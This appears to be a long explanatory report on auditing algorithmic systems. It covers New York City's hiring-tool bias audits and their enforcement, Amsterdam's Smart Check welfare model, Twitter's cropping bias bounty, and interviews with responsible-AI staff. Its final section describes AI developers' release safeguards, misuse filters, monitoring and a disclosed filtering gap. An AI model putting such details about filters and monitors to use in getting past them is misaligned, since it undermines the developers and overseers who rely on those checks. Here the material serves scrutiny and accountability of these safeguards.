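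The law covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores CVs or ranks applicants. An employer that uses one to hire or promote people in the city must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. In principle, this made bias audits standard practice. Researchers and state auditors have since tried to find out how many employers comply.

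### How an impact ratio works

A bias audit compares how a tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool selects 45% of men and 30% of women. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 0.67. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method may be discriminatory, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to select at least 36% of women.

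The guideline is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not require employers to meet it. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

When a tool scores applicants and leaves the selection to the employer, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, the best possible result. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 150 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a third of a man's.

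Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 of these audits and concluded that many use measures that do not reflect how employers use the tools. The audit company Holistic AI had warned the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that wrote the rules and enforces the law, that certain distributions of scores could make the measure misleading. It submitted this comment, listed in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, before the city settled the rules.

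### What the audits leave out

The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejects nearly everyone over 50 or most disabled applicants could have perfect impact ratios. The ratios also don't show whether the people a tool selects are good at the job.

Missing data can distort the ratios for the groups that the audits do cover. Many applicants decline to state their sex or race, so an auditor cannot assign them to a group. If 200 of 1,000 applicants did not give their sex, for example, the auditor would have to calculate the ratios for men and women from the other 800.

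| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded | 160 of 400 (40%) | 144 of 400 (36%) | 0.90 |
| Sex not recorded | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.20 |
| All | 210 of 500 (42%) | 154 of 500 (31%) | 0.73 |

The auditor would see only the first row and report 0.90, although the tool's real ratio is below the guideline. The example is extreme because people who withhold their sex would have to fare very differently from those who state it. But Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often determine whether a ratio met the guideline.

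Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes sense for a sample of 1,000 applicants, where such a group has fewer than 20 members and selecting one more of them would raise its selection rate by over five percentage points. It makes much less sense for large employers, because the limit is a percentage rather than a number of people. The hospital group NYU Langone Health told DCWP that it had received 368,536 applications in a year. A group of 7,000 applicants would fall below 2% of that total, although 7,000 people are plenty for a reliable estimate. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

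Employers that use the same vendor's tool may pool their data for an audit, which produces larger samples but can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose ten employers of equal size pool their data. Nine select 40% of men and 40% of women, while the tenth selects 40% of men and 20% of women. The pooled ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.95, and all ten can publish it, including the employer whose ratio is 0.5.

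*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can exclude certain periods from the historical data, as long as the report discloses this. Most employers rent their tools from a vendor, so they and their auditors usually cannot examine the software or its training data directly.

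### How the city narrowed its own law

Local Law 144 applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a phrase DCWP had to define. DCWP published drafts of the rule in September and December 2022 and held a public hearing after each, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law* (2023) reports that when DCWP adopted the final rule in April 2023, it also postponed enforcement from 15 April to 5 July.

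The final rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. If an employer bases 40% of its decision on a software score, 35% on an interview and 25% on experience, the software is covered. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, the software is no longer covered, although the score still accounts for a third of the decision and could easily determine who gets the job.

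Many comments on the second draft concerned this narrower definition, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment*. Groves and colleagues (2024) analysed the public comments and interviewed auditors. Gerchick and colleagues summarise that study as finding that industry lobbying helped to shape both the definition and the choice to leave out characteristics such as age and disability. The city thus weakened the audit requirement before any employer had to meet it.

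There were reasonable arguments for a lighter law. NYU Langone objected that having to notify candidates ten business days before using a tool would prolong staff shortages. Another commenter argued that the alternative to software is a person who glances at a CV for ten seconds and leaves no record of the reasons. No law requires employers to disclose how biased their human recruiters are, so a costly audit could lead them to abandon a tool with known faults for recruiters whose biases nobody has measured. These are good arguments for keeping audits cheap and notices quick, but they don't explain why an employer that relies on software should be able to avoid an audit by adjusting the weight it gives the software's output.

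Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. They do not have to tell the city that they use a tool, or explain why they think the law does not apply to it. The city does not keep a public collection of audits, so anyone who wants to know which employers have published one has to search their websites.

### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues organised such a search in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

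| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The researchers drew the sample from a list that included employers whose audits they had already found in July, so the 5% is probably higher than the share among similar employers.

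These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use a hiring tool, or might use one that the rule does not cover. It may be breaking the law because it is unaware of the law or is still looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look, or sent its notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has violated the law.

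The true compliance rate depends on how many employers had a covered tool, which nobody knows. If 10% of the 391 did, the 18 published audits would mean that nearly half complied. If 60% did, only 8% complied. These calculations also assume that every employer that posted an audit was required to, but at least one published its audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered.

The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audits that the search had missed, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply. That last reply shows that the law can change an employer's behaviour without producing an audit, but not whether applicants were better off.

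Even published audits were hard to find. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages in search of one, and fewer than a third of the documents they flagged as possible audits were audits. Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* in September 2023 that searches and tips from lawyers had uncovered five companies' results. Wright and colleagues had found audits from 14 employers a month earlier.

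Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, spending hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They ended up with 44 reports, some of which covered several tools. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published one. More than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, but much of that software may not score or select anyone, so these figures don't establish the compliance rate either. The researchers also noticed employers and auditors replacing an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so anyone checking whether a tool had become fairer would have needed a saved copy of the earlier version.

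### Why the published results look so good

The audits that employers did publish were very favourable. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in 13 reports, and only nine were below the 0.8 guideline. Yet auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that, in their experience, many hiring tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below it.

Selective publication would explain the contrast. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues about clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also identified an employer that published an audit with low ratios for two groups and later took it down. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

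An employer has good reason to keep a bad audit result private, because a low ratio can serve as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit or prompt a federal investigation. The fine for violating Local Law 144 is $500 to $1,500 a day. At the higher rate, a single violation that lasted all year would cost $547,500, which may be much less than losing a lawsuit. The law does not say whether each tool, job posting or applicant counts as a separate violation, so the total could be higher. An employer's lawyers might still advise it to risk the fine, especially if enforcement seems unlikely. They might also advise against commissioning an audit at all, since a company cannot be forced to hand over a result it does not have.

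This is a version of the incentive explanation, but the incentive is avoiding the cost of a lawsuit rather than keeping users engaged. If it is right, stronger enforcement alone might produce more audits without making the law work well, because employers would still want to choose lenient auditors and favourable data. One remedy would be a safe harbour, which would protect employers from liability for the results they publish. This would encourage honest reporting but could also deprive rejected applicants of their best evidence.

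### How the city looked for violations

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to enforce the audit requirement. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains how to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit. But a rejected applicant rarely knows whether the employer used software in the decision, let alone how much weight it was given.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that DCWP had received very few complaints and had not checked whether its system for receiving them worked. State auditors tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA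 Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. State auditors examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. An agency with the power to question the companies might have cleared some of these. But the state auditors used the same public material as DCWP, so the gap suggests that DCWP missed violations visible on employers' own websites.

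The agency had not expected to do this work. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga, then the commissioner, told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described an "education-first approach" and said the agency had not received a significant number of complaints. DCWP had arranged for the city's technology office to help fill the gap in expertise, and that office had advised on the rules. But the Comptroller found that DCWP did not consult the office when deciding whether companies had violated the rules. Staff also did not use the agency's own enforcement workbook.

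A lack of money can explain why DCWP reviewed only 32 companies, but it explains less well why the agency didn't use a workbook that already existed or ask for help that was available. Those failures look more like inertia, since the city had assigned enforcement of the law to an agency whose routines dealt with other subjects.

DCWP agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could help with the central difficulty because it might show how a recruiter uses a score in practice, but DCWP would first have to identify which employers to visit.

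### A more aggressive agency in 2026

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes his first three months. The agency sued a food delivery company over couriers' pay, won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged illegal fees, and settled with delivery platforms for more than $5 million. The overview mentions no case under Local Law 144.

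Food delivery platforms have to send DCWP monthly reports, which help it spot violations quickly, and the agency knows which companies to ask. Under Local Law 144, the hiring law, it receives no regular reports and has no list of the employers that use covered tools, so even a much more determined commissioner would start with little information.

Levine may yet turn to hiring tools. By November he had a larger budget, more staff and a new research division that could handle complex data. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City Council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local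 Law 25 of 2026*. If employers publish many more audits once DCWP begins to fine them, that would strongly support the enforcement explanation, because the audits' cost and the risk of lawsuits would not have changed.

### Audit duties elsewhere

States have borrowed parts of New York City's approach, but not always its audit requirement. Connecticut's law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on the city's Local Law 144 but requires written notices instead of bias audits. Cunningham and Witt note that earlier versions of the bill would also have required employers to give the main reasons for an adverse decision. Courts may consider evidence that an employer tested its tool for bias, so employers have some incentive to audit voluntarily.

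Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI, but by mid-June the state had postponed the rules on how to do so. The Illinois law addresses discrimination more directly than New York City's, which only requires employers to measure it. However, a worker who suspects discrimination may struggle to prove it without the statistics an audit would provide.

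The European Union's Digital Services Act, which also governs the moderation reports described earlier, requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) compares this duty with Local Law 144. The European Commission designates the companies that must comply, which avoids New York's uncertainty about who is covered and would make a missing audit an obvious violation. The auditor must also judge whether the platform has met its legal obligations. If the verdict is not fully positive, the company must explain what it will do about the auditor's recommendations, whereas a New York employer can publish a poor impact ratio without explanation.

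Under both laws, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep its clients has a reason to be lenient. One commenter warned DCWP about this in January 2023, pointing out that financial regulators supervise auditors as well as companies. Air pollution research cited by Wright and colleagues supports the concern, having found false data in reports from both companies and their outside auditors.

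## Case reports and interviews from organisations that tried audits

Some New York employers paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them, according to auditors. Outsiders seldom learn what an organisation does with an unpublished audit. In a few cases they have found out because a city opened its files, a company published its own findings or employees agreed to talk to researchers. These accounts help explain why organisations keep or drop a measure, but they come from organisations and people who were unusually willing to share information.

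### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, software that would choose which benefit applications to investigate. Caseworkers had always made that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year.

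Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after the authorities, using an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The city chose a type of model whose predictions staff could understand, and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. It also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies reviewed and approved the model.

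The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate to run everyone through an algorithm when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later called the council's input valuable, which is fair given the changes it won but doesn't show that it opposed the project.

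### Four ways to measure the bias

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations, then tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and summary data. Its analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, compares how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

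| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth, where its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted every group to bear an equal share of needless investigations.

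A model usually cannot be fair on all four measures if errors are more common in one group's applications. Suppose two groups each submit 100 applications, with errors in 40 from the first group and 20 from the second. A model that catches three-quarters of the errors and wrongly flags ten people in each group is fair by the city's measure. But 25% of its flags in the first group are wrong, compared with 40% in the second.

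By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and those with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. They were biased against women and Dutch nationals instead.

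To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had warranted investigation and more to those who had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

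### The live pilot

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the city's register entry. People still made the final decisions. One employee checked whether each flagged application really needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third decided whether to pay the benefit.

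| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged | Ability to find problem cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women | – |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% | – |
| Corrected model, in tests | About equal | Men | 20% more accurate than caseworkers |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% | No better than caseworkers |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did, although the city had built it to flag fewer. One likely reason is that more than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Suppose a model correctly flags 70% of problem applications and wrongly flags 30% of the others. If half of 1,000 applications have problems, it flags 500, and 70% of those flags are correct. If only 70 have problems, it still flags 328,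 and 15% of those flags are correct.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the score at which the model flagged someone. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The correction may have worked only on the data the city used to develop it. Chance may also have played a part. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. If it had wrongly flagged 240 of the men and 294 of the women, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

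The accounts also disagree about the pilot's design. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could see that the model was biased but could not tell whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants better.

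In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown enormous bias. The team had wanted about another year to improve it. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Whether Amsterdam's safeguards worked

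The safeguards worked in that the city discovered the problems while the system was small, and the person in charge acted on them. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias. Only an investigation by journalists established that Rotterdam's model was biased too.

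The earlier safeguards were less effective. The bias tests, outside reviews and correction all suggested that the model was ready, and the city learned otherwise only when it used the model on new applications. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, thought the whole approach was wrong. He argued that a model corrected for nationality could still discriminate against a smaller group, such as migrant women, and that the city should not use past behaviour to judge what people would do next. If he and the Participation Council were right, a good review would have stopped the project before it reached real applicants.

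Stopping Smart Check also ended the project's most unusual safeguard, the bias test of the caseworkers. The city went back to the manual process, which its own analysis had found to be biased against the same groups as the model in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said the choice was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

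The caseworkers may have been less biased than the model, in which case returning to them was reasonable. But nobody can tell whether their bias has grown or shrunk unless the city keeps measuring it. The test was part of the Smart Check project and not of the department's ordinary work, much like the new letters that US cities stopped sending after a trial. Politicians also have more to fear from a biased algorithm than from similarly biased caseworkers, especially after the childcare scandal.

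Amsterdam's openness is unusual. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's recruitment system, points out that there are few independent evaluations of AI that governments have deployed. A city that tests its model, shares the results and cancels the project gives critics far more material than one that never tests, so other officials could wrongly conclude that it is safer not to test.

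### Public registers of algorithms

Before the pilot, Amsterdam described Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register, which is meant to inform citizens about the algorithms their government uses. In the *Researchworthiness* entry, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it selected applications better than staff did. The pilot supported neither claim. The entry now lists the model as "out of use", but as of its last change in September 2025 it still contained both claims and no results from the pilot. Even a complete register can therefore mislead readers if no one is responsible for updating it.

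The United Kingdom has turned a similar transparency measure from a pilot into a requirement. In November 2021, the government launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies explain what an algorithmic tool does, what data it uses and how people oversee it. A few bodies published records during a pilot in 2022, and in February 2024 the government announced that central government departments would have to use the standard. By January 2025, public bodies had published only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee.

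The standard was thus compulsory well before it was common in practice. As with New York's audits, the number of records does not give a compliance rate, although a government should be able to list its own departments' tools more easily than a city can find out what private employers use.

### Twitter's cropping audit and bias bounty

Twitter's best-known audit began with a complaint in September 2020, when Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that the site's automatic image cropping favoured his face over that of a Black colleague. The software predicted which part of a picture people would want to see first and cropped the picture around it. Other users then ran their own tests with people of different races, sexes and ages, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021).

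Twitter's own researchers tested its image-cropping model and confirmed that it did not treat everyone fairly. *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, which separately tested the model for social class bias, summarises their result as a bias towards lighter-skinned people and women. Twitter concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. In May 2021 it began showing photos of standard proportions uncropped on phones, according to a company post republished by Machine Learning Times.

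That summer, Twitter invited outsiders to look for further problems. Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to people who report security flaws, and Twitter applied the idea to bias. Its *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) ran from 30 July to 6 August. Entrants received the model's code and competed for $7,000 in prizes, Tech Brew (2021) reports.

Entrants found several biases that the original complaint had not covered. According to 9to5Mac, one showed that the model favoured Latin script over Arabic, and another that it favoured emoji with lighter skin. The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) lists older and disabled people among those the model disadvantaged. At $7,000 plus staff time, the contest was a cheap way to find problems that an internal team might not have thought of.

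The bounty is weaker evidence that Twitter would have accepted outside scrutiny of a system it depended on. The company had already started to abandon automatic cropping, so a bad result could do little commercial damage. A bounty for the algorithm that ranks posts would have been a harder test, because fixing a problem there could have reduced the time people spent on the site.

In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off about half of its employees, including most of the ethics team that had run the bounty. Cuts on that scale are poor evidence that anyone had judged the team's audits useless. Saving money is a simpler explanation, although Musk could have spared the team if he had valued its work highly. The team's change to cropping was easier to keep than its audits, because showing a whole photo takes no continuing effort, while an audit needs staff.

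Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the team, later co-founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that has run bias bounties with other organisations. The method therefore stayed in use after the team ended, but it is unclear how many companies have used it on their own products.

### Why recommendations stall

Before joining Twitter, Chowdhury helped study why this kind of work is fragile. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. All did some "responsible AI" work, which means finding and preventing harm from AI systems. Fourteen worked on it alone, and 11 did it in addition to their official jobs. They most often said that their organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity or the threat of regulation.

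Many interviewees had trouble showing that their work mattered. Their employers measured clicks, new users and revenue, none of which rises when somebody prevents harm. If a reviewer stops a faulty feature, the company's figures show the delayed launch but not the complaints the feature would have caused. Some interviewees tried to make a financial case for their work by arguing that problems cost much less to fix before a launch than after.

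One interviewee described building prototypes for particular regions that were "not meant to be scaled", and having to step in to make that clear to colleagues. The danger was that a system would spread before anyone had finished checking it. This can happen even when a company hasn't dropped a safeguard, if it treats a prototype as a finished product.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Their colleagues were usually friendly but had a launch date to meet. Ethics staff generally could not delay a launch themselves, and one said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to delay one for them. Product teams often consulted them only after training a model, when changes were expensive.

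Metrics were a problem here too. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that it would lose more money without a safeguard than with one, but he never saw evidence that strong. Another interviewee said product teams often feared that ethics recommendations would make their models less accurate, but in his experience they did not. If he was right, some teams were resisting safeguards because of a mistaken fear about accuracy.

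Frequent reorganisations harmed ethics work, apparently unintentionally. One intern had three managers in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried. Ethics staff relied on personal relationships to get anything done, and each reorganisation broke some of those relationships. This is some of the most direct evidence for the inertia explanation.

These obstacles also seem to exist outside Western companies. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or were closely involved in red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system fail in order to find its weaknesses. The interviewees also described resistance and inertia in their organisations, and said that some risks to vulnerable users became visible only after release. More than half had been doing the work for less than a year, so they could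 say little about what happened to safeguards over time.

Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. That is the share of auditors, not of recommendations, so an auditor whose clients followed 49 recommendations out of 50 would still be among the 80%.

### Whose accounts these are

The people in these studies volunteered. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Rakova and colleagues found participants partly by asking earlier ones for names, which tends to select people who know and agree with each other. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because frustrated employees may be more eager to talk, while those at the most secretive companies may be unable to.

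Interviews also tend to give one side of a disagreement. A product manager who rejected a recommendation might have had a good reason, such as a test showing that the recommended measure did not work, but researchers rarely spoke to that manager. Researchers who interview advocates of safeguards are therefore unlikely to hear about many justified removals, even if such removals are common.

Ali and colleagues interviewed one director outside the field. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six people are too few to support an estimate,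 but their answers suggest that some teams are so isolated that nobody asks for their advice in the first place.

### Practices that became routine

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the largest review, gives a more hopeful picture of the past few years. It covers 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, many participants had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had usually did it on their own initiative or after a public scandal. In studies since 2023, many participants described established company procedures. Some employers count good documentation towards staff performance targets.

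Early studies found that practitioners rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work, but by 2024 data scientists and product managers were adapting them to fit their existing procedures. Rakova and colleagues had seen an earlier stage of this process. At several organisations, managers created a full-time team only after volunteers had, in effect, run a pilot by investigating possible bias in models that were about to be deployed.

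The later studies found more established procedures, which is evidence against the claim that piloted safety measures rarely become standard, at least within individual companies. But this may be partly because they interviewed more people with official responsible AI jobs. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they reported a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. However, a change in attitudes is easier to report than a change in what companies release.

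More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give this work a low priority. A study can report the problem when only a few participants mentioned it, so the count does not show that three-quarters of companies give it a low priority. The typical interview study had about 27 participants, and only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment. All the reviewers had published studies that met their inclusion criteria, so they were partly summarising their own work.

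Some of the new routines may be weak even where companies have made them standard. Practitioners told researchers that short deadlines forced them to do superficial bias tests, and that documentation could turn into a box-ticking exercise. In finance, healthcare and human resources, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement without giving anyone the expertise to do it.

### What helped

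Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when product teams consulted them at the design stage, while changes were still easy to make. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of every project and sent sensitive cases to a committee for approval. They mostly liked this system because catching a risky project no longer depended on a persuasive colleague noticing it. Others made more progress by avoiding the word "ethics" and presenting a problem as a matter of product quality.

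Participants in a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues wanted people at several levels, from employees to outside board members, to be able to veto an AI system. A veto would deal directly with the lack of authority over launches. It would also make mistakes by ethics staff more harmful, since a mistaken veto could keep a useful product from people who need it.

Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often used existing or expected regulation to persuade managers to pay for their work, especially at companies with strong legal departments. Customer demand also helped. Practitioners also wanted tools that fitted how they already developed and tested models.

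These remedies are harder for start-ups to adopt, because their staff may understand the need for bias testing but have little time or money for it. Large companies can afford a dedicated team and a review committee, while a small company may depend on a single employee who cares about the problem and lose the safeguard when that person leaves.

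## What AI developers' release records show

Large AI developers publish their safety policies, changes to those policies and sometimes outsiders' reviews. Readers can use these documents to follow a safeguard through several generations of models, but the documents show what a company announced more reliably than what it did. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, activated filters against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025. In August 2026 it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filtering, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reader of the original announcement would have assumed that the filters were working throughout.

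Most of the evidence here comes from Anthropic, and less open companies may behave differently.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. OpenAI at first published only a version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It published two intermediate versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

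OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, withholding the largest version for nine months as a temporary safeguard. Its check for misuse before the final release was weak because until then the public could misuse only the smaller versions. OpenAI also could not undo any release once people had downloaded the model.

Anthropic offers its models as an online service, so it can choose who uses them and change the safeguards after release. In early April 2026 it began giving a few organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release. Less than three months later, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Fable 5 shares its base model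 with Mythos 5, which only selected partners received. Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse for hacking and biology, some of which Mythos 5 lacks.

Anthropic kept this split in November 2026, when it made Fable 5.2 generally available and let organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for Mythos 5.2. For most users, it had replaced restricted access with filters. Whether filters are an adequate replacement depends on how well they work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false positives, or harmless requests that the filters block. This helps biologists, but it would weaken the safeguard if the updated filters also blocked fewer dangerous requests.

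By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company's misuse filters were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The company had brought back restrictions after a period of wider release. A count that stopped in June would not have included this change.

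Anthropic also runs production monitors based on interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, but it does not yet treat them as a primary defence.

### The commitment to pause

A developer that restricts access loses some customers, but it could fall behind its competitors if it stops development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required the company to have stricter safeguards in place before going further with a model that reached a certain level of dangerous capability. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind.

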